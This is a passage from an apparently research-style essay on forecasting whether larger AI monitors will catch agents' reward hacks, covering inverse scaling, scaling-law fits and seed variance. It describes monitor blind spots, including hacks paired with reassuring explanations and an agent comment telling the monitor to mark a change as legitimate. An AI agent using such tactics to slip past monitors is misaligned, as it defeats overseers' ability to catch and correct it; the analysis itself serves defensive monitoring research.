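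Let $t$ be the chance that the model has learned the real task and $q$ the chance that it has learned the distractor. If it has learned the real task, it answers correctly. If it has learned only the distractor, it answers wrongly, and if it has learned neither, it guesses between two options. Treating the two chances as independent, its accuracy is

$$t + (1-t)\,\frac{1-q}{2}$$

The table shows two families of monitors with the same accuracy at the first three sizes. The monitors have to classify hacks that come with a reassuring explanation, and the distractor task is to judge whether the explanation sounds good.

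| Size | First family: $q$, $t$ | Accuracy | Second family: $q$, $t$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0 | 45% | 0.10, 0 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.60, 0 | 20% | 0.60, 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.10 | 14.5% | 0.71, 0 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.60 | 60% | 0.80, 0 | 10% |

In the first family, the third monitor has begun to learn the real task, but its growing attention to the distractor hides its progress. The miss rate rises from 55% to 80% to 85.5% over the first three sizes, then falls to 40% at the fourth. In the second family, it keeps rising, to 90%. A forecaster who sees only the three falling accuracies cannot tell the families apart, even by fitting a curve to them, because each accuracy depends on two unknowns.

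A second set of cases can. Suppose the developer also tests the monitors on harmless transcripts with equally reassuring explanations. Now the distractor gives the right answer, so accuracy on these cases is

$$t + (1-t)\,\frac{1+q}{2}$$

The sum of the two accuracies minus 1 equals $t$. At the third size, both families' monitors flag 14.5% of the hacks, but the first family's monitor gets 95.5% of the harmless transcripts right and the second family's gets 85.5%, so $t$ is 10% in the first family and zero in the second. The second monitor can't distinguish hacks from harmless transcripts because it flags 14.5% of each, whereas the first flags only 4.5% of the harmless transcripts.

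This calculation assumes that $q$ and $t$ are the same for both sets and that a monitor with neither skill guesses evenly. It gives only the current value of $t$. A positive value suggests that recovery has begun, but zero does not rule out later recovery.

NeQA provides some evidence that real models work this way. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) split the task into answering ordinary questions and understanding negation. As models grew, they improved steadily at ordinary questions, but their understanding of negation followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden transition. Together, the two curves produced the overall trend on NeQA, which shifted from inverse to U-shaped to positive as the researchers used more powerful prompting methods or model families. If a monitor's real task also has a sudden transition, measuring $t$ may give little advance warning.

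Wei and colleagues mention another limitation of measuring the skills separately, which is that the distractor task can help with the real task as well as compete with it. Identifying what a beagle is not requires knowing what a beagle is, and a monitor may have to understand an agent's explanation before it can detect that the explanation is false.

### Declines that only larger models show

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise a sentence and ignore any command in it, such as one to list the seven dwarves. Performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ operations of training compute and then declined in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues think small models could not copy the sentence, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest began to obey the inserted commands. A forecaster who had only models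 below $10^{21}$ operations would have predicted continued improvement. The task measures loss instead of accuracy, so part of the decline could come from models becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong.

A similar decline can appear while a single model is training. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. They tested each model at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. They used ten tasks from the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions.

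On five of the tasks, including Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, performance clearly fell during training, and it fell faster in larger models. On three more, only the largest model or the two largest appeared to decline. On one of these three, Resisting Correction, larger Pythia models generally did better, but the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse as training continued. None of the smaller models did. A forecaster who saw only the models up to 6.9 billion parameters would have expected the largest to do best.

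This decline also starts at different sizes in different model families. Michaelov and Bergen note that among the Anthropic models in the contest, only the 52-billion-parameter model began to decline on Resisting Correction, while the 13-billion model did not. They had only one training run for each Pythia size, so the late decline of the 12-billion model might be peculiar to that run.

Even so, copies saved during training can provide cheap warnings. They can show that the largest existing monitor catches fewer hacks of some class late in training than it did earlier, which a comparison of finished monitors might not reveal. The developer may first have to turn each saved copy into a working monitor, but that costs much less than training a larger model.

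### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat curve can combine an improving trend and a worsening one. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this in MMLU exam questions, where accuracy stays flat in smaller models and then rises sharply. They tested 56 models from many families and sorted the 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured each question's difficulty by averaging how close the models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply came to giving the correct option a probability of 1.

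On the hardest questions, performance first fell and then rose as training compute increased. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. Before accuracy rose sharply, the two trends roughly cancelled out. Overall performance began to climb when performance on the easiest questions started to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five other tasks.

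One of the hard questions asks which way heat "doesn't" flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct option, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of only 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the option that would have been correct without the negation. NeQA questions have the same kind of distractor, but this question comes from an ordinary exam.

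A monitor's overall miss rate could hide opposing trends. Suppose half of a class of hacks are blatant and half are subtle. Over three model sizes, the miss rate falls from 50% to 40% to 30% on the blatant hacks and rises from 70% to 80% to 90% on the subtle ones. The overall miss rate is 60% at every size, so a forecaster who looks only at that figure would conclude that size makes no difference.

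The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern. The weakest models guess on nearly everything, so they perform about equally on all questions. If the researchers sort the questions by how well somewhat better models do on them, the groups' scores have to spread apart as models improve, even if the differences between groups are partly accidental. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the trends with another would test this.

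Wu and Lo also turned their finding into a forecasting method, *Slice-and-Sandwich*. It fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the take-off point, averages them, and converts the result into accuracy. The method predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve did not. But this was not a real forecast, because the researchers had located the take-off point from the complete data and chose the type of curve for each group after seeing the trends. They used a quadratic for the hard questions, and a quadratic fitted to a decline that is levelling off always turns upwards eventually, regardless of how larger models perform.

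### Later models and longer reasoning

Later models do well on many of the contest's tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of them to three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens however long they reasoned, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. These models differ from those of 2022 in both training and size, so their success does not show that size alone would have been enough. The nine tasks also do not include Prompt Injection, where McKenzie and colleagues thought performance was most likely to keep getting worse.

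Gema and colleagues mainly studied whether longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy. They wrote simple counting questions with irrelevant details. In one, the model has a board game and a video game and must say how many games it has. The irrelevant detail is a 13% probability that they came from abroad. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly without reasoning, but after long reasoning it doubled 13 and answered 26. Across all questions of this type, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer.

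On questions with five distracting details, DeepSeek R1 scored 70% on its shorter answers and 30% on its longer ones. This drop did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Long reasoning may therefore have been partly a sign that the model was already confused, rather than the cause of its errors. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both set-ups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

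*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a similar decline on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Training can change this kind of trend. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning hurt an audio model until researchers trained it with rewards for the quality of its reasoning. Longer reasoning could plausibly hurt a monitor too, because an agent's transcript is full of irrelevant details. A developer comparing monitors of different sizes should therefore keep the reasoning budget the same, along with the prompt.

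Performance can also decline with size on ordinary tests that weren't chosen to show such declines. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families on eight standard benchmarks of questions about images. They compared every pair of models within a family on every category with at least 20 questions. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. On jigsaw questions, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84%, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62%.

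Only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons, so some of them are probably due to chance. Models within a family also sometimes differed in training data or components as well as size. Of the 171 combinations of family and category with at least one such case, 87% had curves that went both up and down rather than falling steadily. A fall from one size to the next is therefore weak evidence that the following size will do worse again.

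### Which monitor failures might reverse

None of these studies tested monitors on hacks, so applying their results to monitoring requires inference. But each of the four causes has a plausible counterpart in a monitor, and McKenzie and colleagues have views on which kinds of decline are likely to reverse.

A monitor may judge style instead of conduct. It is easier to judge whether code is tidy and an explanation is clear than whether the work meets the request, so judging style could act as a distractor task. Something like this may have happened in the study by Deshpande and colleagues, when monitors mistook degenerate solutions for poor engineering. McKenzie and colleagues think performance on distractor tasks follows a U-shape, falling and then rising as models grow, because a model may eventually become capable of the harder task. Nobody knows how to predict the model size at which that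 happens.

Misleading examples could affect a monitor whose prompt contains a few sample hacks. If the agent edits the test files in every sample, a larger monitor may learn to look for edited test files and miss hacks that don't edit them. McKenzie and colleagues think performance could plausibly recover in larger models here too, since a more capable model can rely more on the instructions and less on the examples. But the developer has no reason to wait for that, because adding more varied examples takes little effort.

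Unwanted imitation could lead a monitor to accept a confident false account. The training text presumably includes many people who believed an explanation because it sounded confident, and a model that predicts such text better may also repeat their mistake. McKenzie and colleagues find it harder to predict how scale affects failures with this cause. Larger models might learn when a familiar pattern is unreliable, or they might reproduce it more faithfully. GPT-4's success on Modus Tollens shows that a model can overcome a failure of this type, but this is only one task, and its correct answer is always "yes".

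The least promising case is a monitor that obeys text inside the transcript, such as a comment by the agent that reviewers have approved the change and the monitor should mark it as legitimate. McKenzie and colleagues group the Prompt Injection task with the strong priors, whose trends they also find hard to predict, but they expect this weakness to keep getting worse with size because standard training does not teach a model to distinguish its instructions from the material it is reading. Training models to follow instructions may add to the problem, since the models with the worst scores on Prompt Injection at large scale came from families with such training. They suggest marking the different parts of the input during training. A developer whose monitor has this weakness should try that instead of waiting for a larger monitor.

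PaLM's results roughly agree with these expectations. The largest model did well on both tasks with misleading examples, but scored below the smallest on all four tasks with strong priors. On the four distractor tasks, performance recovered strongly on one, slightly on another and not at all on the other two, although GPT-4 later did well on one of those two. But there are only eleven tasks, and the researchers assigned the causes after seeing that performance fell. Michaelov and Bergen also found that the categories do not clearly separate the tasks that get worse during training from those that don't.

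A real blind spot may also have several causes. If a monitor misses hacks that come with a confident explanation, it may be imitating credulous people, judging the explanation by its style, or treating a claim that the work needs no further review as an instruction. The developer can narrow down the cause by editing the transcripts. If the monitor catches the hacks when the explanation is rewritten in clumsy prose, the style was probably the cause. If removing the claim about review has the same effect, the monitor was probably following it as an instruction, and a larger version may well do so too.

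## Fitting one task's curve and extending it

If the larger monitors in a family have done better on some class of hacks, the developer can fit a curve to the family's results and extend it to a monitor that does not exist yet. Researchers have tried this on many language tasks, mostly in back-tests against larger models they had already trained. The forecasts have been good for averages over many tasks and when the curve was extended only a short way. But a blind spot is a single task, often one that the small models can hardly do at all.

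### The two-step fit

The usual procedure predicts a task score by way of pretraining loss, because loss follows scale more regularly than scores do. The forecaster trains several small models on the same data and records each one's training compute $C$, its loss $L$ on some held-out text, and its score on the task. The first fit describes how loss falls with compute:

$$L = E + \lambda C^{-\eta}$$

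$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, while $\lambda$ and $\eta$ determine how far above $E$ the loss starts and how quickly it falls. The second fit describes how the score changes with loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used an exponential curve for the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}$$

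At high loss the last term is close to zero, so the error stays near $\epsilon$. As the loss comes down, the error falls faster and faster. Other researchers use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

$$\text{Accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\kappa (L - L_0)}}$$

Here accuracy rises from $b$, usually the level of guessing, towards $b + a$, and rises most steeply when the loss is $L_0$. To forecast the larger model's accuracy, one enters its planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. For a monitor, the AUC on one class of hacks could replace accuracy.

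Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. In their main test, they fitted the loss curve to five small models, and the error curve to those five and a sixth with 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as training the other six combined. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error on one collection, and by 0.14% and 2.94% on the other two.

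Forecasts for individual tasks were much worse. On the four tasks that Gadre and colleagues list separately, the forecasts were off by 2% to 82%. The largest errors were on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. If a model's true error rate were 30%, a forecast that was off by 80% would be either 54% or 6%. The forecast of the average was accurate presumably because forecasts that were too high offset others that were too low. A developer who cares about one blind spot has only one forecast, so its error isn't offset.

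The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection. The researchers started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points or more. Many blind spots would not meet that requirement, because the small monitors barely detect the hacks.

Some forecasts for narrower sets of tasks have been accurate over short extrapolations. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) studied models that reason by generating images, with five training runs at each size. Curves fitted to models of 7.6 to 130 million parameters predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2% on a group of text tasks and 8% on a curve-tracing task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first. Its forecasts were off by less than 3 points on average for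 models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The fit excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy.

A developer often has to extrapolate further. Going from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter monitor, with training data growing in proportion, multiplies the compute by about 77. If small monitors barely beat guessing on a blind spot, this fit would also have left out most of the developer's runs.

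### Where the errors enter

An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. With the exponential curve, an error of $\delta$ in the loss changes the predicted error rate by about

$$\gamma(\epsilon - \text{Err})\,\delta$$

The term in brackets is how far the error rate has fallen from its starting value, so the same mistake in the loss shifts the forecast more as models improve. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 75%. If the loss is off by 0.02, the forecast moves by 0.4 points when the error rate is 65% and by 1.6 points when it is 35%. Gadre and colleagues' loss forecasts were off by 0.7%, which is about 0.02 for a loss of 3, so mistakes in the loss are usually a minor problem.

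The second fit is less reliable because its three constants depend on a few scores, most of them from weak models. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of this fit, the forecast's error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model was about a fifth the size of the target model. A developer whose largest monitor is a twentieth of the target size has no score from a model that close to the target.

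The procedure also assumes that models with the same loss get the same score. Du and colleagues found this for models trained on the same text, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Fitting the second curve to only one model family is safer. Even then, most monitors have been further trained to follow instructions, a step Gadre and colleagues did not study. They also found that loss could be hard to predict on text unlike the training data. For models trained on web text filtered for English, forecasts of the loss on code were often far off, though forecasts for German were reliable. Forecasts for a monitor that reads coding transcripts may have the same problem.

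### Curves that small models cannot tell apart

Even with exact measurements, several curves may fit the small models' scores equally well. Suppose the developer gives three monitors pairs of transcripts, and each monitor has to pick the one transcript in each pair that contains a hack. Guessing gives 50%, and the expected score equals the AUC. The three monitors, each twice the size of the one before, score about 52%, 54% and 57%. The table compares two logistic curves that fit these scores, one that eventually rises to 100% and one that levels off at 65%.

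| Size step | Curve rising to 100% | Curve levelling off at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 78.0% | 63.8% |

Up to the third monitor, the curves differ by at most about 0.1 points, and telling them apart would take close to a million test pairs. At the fourth size they differ by 2.2 points, which about 2,000 pairs could detect. Adding a monitor of that size would therefore do far more to distinguish the curves than testing the existing three on more pairs.

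The two curves also give different forecasts for the miss rate. Under the normal model used earlier, an AUC of 57% means that the third monitor misses about 92% of the hacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The sixth would miss about 71% on the first curve and 87% on the second. With a margin of 5 points, the gap shrinks on the first curve and persists on the second, but does not disappear on either.

### How many tasks follow a simple curve

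Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had published results. They plotted each score against loss and asked whether it followed a simple curve of the kind used in the second step. Only 18 tasks did, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- **Inverse:** performance gets worse as the loss falls.
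- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changes direction.
- **Noisy:** performance improves, but the results scatter widely.
- **Trendless:** performance shows no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance stays flat and then rises quickly, so an S-shaped curve describes it better.

A logistic curve could fit the breakthrough tasks too. But Lourie and colleagues consider such curves difficult to extrapolate, for the reason the two curves in the table illustrate.

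The trend also depended on choices that seem harmless, such as which held-out text researchers use to measure loss (the validation text). On HellaSwag, models trained on two different collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on a set of 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better than those trained on RedPajama at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better with C4 as the validation text, but switching to the programming languages reversed the order.

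This matters to a developer choosing training data for the larger monitor. One dataset may look better when monitors trained on each are plotted against loss on ordinary web text, and the other may look better when the same monitors are plotted against loss on code. A developer who has already chosen the training data doesn't need to make that comparison, but still has to use the same validation text throughout.

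Lourie and colleagues then compared the results with those of a second group, which had trained its own models and tested them on ten of the same tasks. The trends looked different on three of the ten. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in the first group's results but improved steadily in the second's. The groups had used different model designs and prompts, and the first had offered fewer answer choices. MMLU performance improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, seemed to have no trend in the second group's results because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend emerged more clearly over the first group's wider range.

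The format of a monitor's verdict could matter in the same way. If a developer tests the small monitors with the three verdicts used in *EvilGenie* and the large one with a plain yes or no, a change in the miss rate may come from the format.

Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by sorting complete curves in a reanalysis of existing results, where the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. They did not hold back larger models to see whether each curve would have predicted them, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts, and a task could fit well and still have produced a bad forecast. Some tasks may also be irregular only because all these models were too weak for them. Lourie and colleagues warn that the two groups' data may share biases, and say that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

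The 39% figure is still useful as a rough starting estimate, and it is not far from the 28% of BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues counted as improving smoothly. Before looking at any results, a forecaster should probably give less than even odds that the curve for one class of hacks will have a simple shape. The odds are likely worse for a blind spot, because developers notice blind spots when they fail to improve.

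### Why data from before a break cannot locate it

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change course. It joins several power laws smoothly, and each joint is a break. With a single break, the formula is

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{m}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $y$ could be an error rate and $x$ the model size, the compute or the amount of training data. The break occurs at $x = m$, and a smaller $f$ makes it sharper. When $x$ is far below $m$, the large bracket is close to 1, so $y$ approaches its limit $a$ as an ordinary power law with exponent $c_0$. When $x$ is far above $m$, the bracket is close to $(x/m)^{1/f}$. Raising this to the power $-c_1 f$ gives $(x/m)^{-c_1}$, so the exponent becomes $c_0 + c_1$. If the smallest models only guess, $c_0$ is zero and the curve starts out flat.

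Before the break, $m$, $c_1$ and $f$ can affect the results only through the bracket. A sharp break, with $c_1 = 2$ and $f = 0.2$, lowers the part of the error above $a$ by only 0.0004% at a tenth of the break size and by 1.2% at half the break size. Ordinary chance variation would hide even the 1.2% change, so the early results would look the same whether the break came at ten times the current size, at a hundred times, or never. If the break is gradual instead, with $f = 1$, it already lowers that part of the error by 17% at a tenth of the break size, so the developer would have a warning.

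Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit with four-digit addition. They trained networks on different numbers of examples and averaged over a thousand runs at each number. The break came at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when they included runs with at least 720, well past the break. A developer is also unlikely to train a thousand monitors of each size.

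The formula does have a good record when the data include the break. Caballero and colleagues fitted it and four simpler formulas to results from smaller training sets, then predicted the results for larger ones. It gave the best forecasts on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a plain power law had a slightly lower average error. Caballero and colleagues also acknowledge that with enough segments their formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit alone is little reason to trust its forecasts.

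Choosing a simpler formula does not avoid the problem. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that the simplest power laws cannot describe a flat stretch followed by improvement. A forecaster who fits one to a miss rate that has stayed at 95% therefore rules out a late improvement just by choosing that formula. The paper also notes that most methods produce a single curve with no measure of uncertainty, which makes such a forecast look more certain than it is.

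### Learning from other models' results

One response is to let a neural network learn what curves usually look like. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the histories of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the model's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to a large sample of individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

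Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves used the true later loss. The network's ranges, meant to contain 80% of the results, contained 77.6%. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the logistic curve with a network that used the history of scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

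This method needs the first fifth of the larger model's training run, so it can't make a forecast before training starts. It could still save a developer money. After that first fifth, the developer could turn the saved copies into monitors, measure their miss rates, and stop training if the blind spot is forecast to persist. But a network trained on exam-style questions may not have learned what the curves for hacks look like. Hu and colleagues tested it on 13 tasks that they had left out of its training, and it still predicted better than logistic curves fitted directly to those tasks.

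Another method reduces the number of test cases. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrowed from the statistics of human exams, where a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a correct answer. For a model with ability $\theta$ and a question with difficulty $z_j$, the formula is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j(\theta - z_j)}}$$

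The constant $s_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Truong and colleagues found that $\theta$ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The forecaster can therefore extend that line and calculate the expected score on every question.

The method can reveal progress on hard cases before their scores move much. Suppose $s_j$ is 1 for all hacks, and difficulty is 0 for easy hacks and 3 for hard ones. As $\theta$ rises from −1 to 0 to 1 across three monitors, the catch rate rises from 27% to 50% to 73% on the easy hacks, but only from 2% to 5% to 12% on the hard ones. If $\theta$ keeps rising at the same rate, the monitor two steps later will catch half of the hard hacks. Truong and colleagues tested this approach by estimating ability from only the easier half of a benchmark, and the curves they predicted for the harder half were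 close to the real ones.

The researchers used models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with each size trained on 25 mixtures of data. They first estimated the difficulty of each question from the models trained on five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark to forecast which mixtures would do best at 1 billion parameters. The method matched or beat the usual two-step fit on seven of ten benchmarks. However, the comparison measured how well the methods ranked the mixtures, and ranking is easier than predicting a score to within 5 points.

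This could help a developer who has few examples of each kind of hack. The transcripts assembled by Deshpande and colleagues, for example, contain only 268 hacks of all kinds. But someone first has to run many existing models on the same hacks to estimate their difficulty, and Truong and colleagues caution that difficulties may not carry over to a different test set-up. The formula also assumes that one ability explains all the results, but a hack that monitors miss because the agent's explanation sounds convincing may not simply be a harder version of the others. As long as $s_j$ is positive, predicted performance always rises with ability, so the method cannot forecast that a gap will worsen.

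The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. BoolQ is relevant here because its format resembles a monitor's work, which is to read some text and give a yes-or-no judgement. Of the ten benchmarks Hu and colleagues list, their network's error was also largest on BoolQ, at 5.3 points. Both studies used the same suite of small models, as did the BoolQ results in which Lourie, Hu and Cho saw no trend, so these findings are not independent. They do suggest that small models are of little use for predicting how well larger ones will make such judgements.

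### Tuning the small models properly

Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. The researchers fitted a loss curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million, keeping the best settings they had found at each size. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they found no usable curve. With 64, the curve was clearly visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

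Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one of these near-best combinations 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the small models will tend to look worse than they should, which makes increasing model size look more helpful than it is.

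The same bias could affect monitors that a developer trains on labelled hacks. The prompt and test cases should stay the same across sizes, but the training settings should be tuned for each size, with the most thorough search for the smallest monitors. Small runs use little enough compute to make this practical. Lourie and colleagues estimate that 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters use as much compute as one run at 1 billion.

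Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. When the researchers drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the fitted curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mainly because estimates of $E$, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, varied widely. In a comparison of two network designs, the one that did worse at small scale eventually overtook the other if each design had its own $E$, but never did if both shared the same $E$.

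For a monitor, the corresponding constant is the miss rate that would remain however large the monitor became. Whether a gap will ever disappear depends on that constant, and small models give the least information about it. The developer can estimate the slope near the existing results much better, and that slope matters more for whether the gap will shrink at the next size. The study by Lourie and colleagues covers only loss, so a forecast of a miss rate also includes the uncertainty of the second fit.

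### Fitting a curve to a handful of monitors

A developer with few monitors would find it difficult to borrow a curve from published work with confidence, because many papers leave out what a reader would need to check it. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe how the curve was fitted, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or the trained models. Li and colleagues' refits show that such details can change the resulting law considerably.

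The survey also found that most papers that report their number of data points used fewer than 50, and some used as few as 4. Monitor families fall at the low end of this range, since few developers have more than three to six sizes. A logistic curve whose starting level is known still has three unknown constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three steadily improving results. The formula with one break has six. Saved copies from a training run can add points, but they share that run's peculiarities.

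With so little data, it helps to see how much the forecast depends on each result. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* that a fitted loss curve changes with the range of compute and the models included. They used a statistical model to predict the missing training curves many times and fitted a new scaling law each time, which gave them a range of laws. A developer can more simply refit the curve to different subsets of the monitors.

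Suppose four monitors, each twice the size of the last, have a $d$ of 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.4 on one class of hacks. At a 5% false alarm rate, the largest misses about 60% of them. The developer wants a forecast for a monitor four times as large and fits straight lines to $d$:

| Monitors in the fit | Predicted $d$ | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 2.4 | 24% |
| All four | 2.15 | 31% |
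| Last two | 1.8 | 44% |

All three lines predict that the gap will shrink by much more than 5 points, so that prediction does not depend on which monitors the developer includes. The predicted miss rate varies by 20 points depending on that choice. None of the lines reaches a 10% target at that size, so closing the gap would take a sharp improvement that the existing results do not show.

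## Chance differences between training runs and between test sets

A monitor's score would change if the developer trained it again or tested it on different hacks, but the fits so far treat the score as a fixed result of the monitor's size. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Most scaling curves have only one training run per size, so a jump or dip may come from the seed rather than the size.

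### Training runs that form two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to count or add, using 250 random seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the models on counting sequences of up to 30 numbers and additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sequences of 60 numbers and additions of 40 digits.

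At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did badly, although all the runs had the same training data and settings. As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, and will therefore see a jump.

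Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of learning to recognise some class of hacks at the first of three sizes, 50% at the second and 80% at the third. A developer who trains one monitor of each size could see any of these patterns:

| Which monitors learn the skill | Chance | What the developer would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest | 32% | The skill emerges at the third size |
| The two larger ones | 32% | The skill emerges at the second size |
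| None | 8% | Size does not help |
| All three | 8% | Even the smallest size is enough |
| One fails after a smaller one succeeded | 20% | Larger monitors can be worse |

The probability of success rises steadily in all five cases. Using the same seed number at every size would not help, because the starting values it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those in a larger one.

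Luck does not explain every failure. Single-layer models trained to count all failed on longer sequences, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on. Once the networks had enough capacity, runs split abruptly into two clusters, often at sizes where most runs still failed. If even one of twenty small monitors catches a class of hacks, that size is sufficient, and the developer may only need to train more monitors of that size and keep the best. The developer would have to confirm the result on new cases, since the best of twenty scores is partly luck.

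The clusters also remained under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the strictness of exact-match scoring does not explain them.

### The experiment with reinitialised models

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times, with different random values each time.

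When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups: some scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around 25% or higher on this mixture. Increasing the share of MMLU data had a similar effect to adding parameters. Most of the smaller models failed when the share was 5%, and all of them succeeded when it was above 20%.

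This is weaker evidence than training whole models 80 times. The lower layers kept what they had learned in pretraining, so the runs had most of their training in common. The larger models also went through the data five times and the smaller ones twice, which may explain part of the difference. Success mostly meant learning the answer format. A developer would quickly notice a monitor that never returned a valid verdict, but not one that had failed to learn about a certain kind of hack.

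The number of larger models is also unclear. The main text gives 80 runs for both sizes, but an appendix mentions 20 per mixture for the larger size. If there were 20 and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### Whole models trained from different seeds

Some evidence comes from complete training runs, though mostly for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Michaelov and Bergen had found late declines in the same model family using one run per size.

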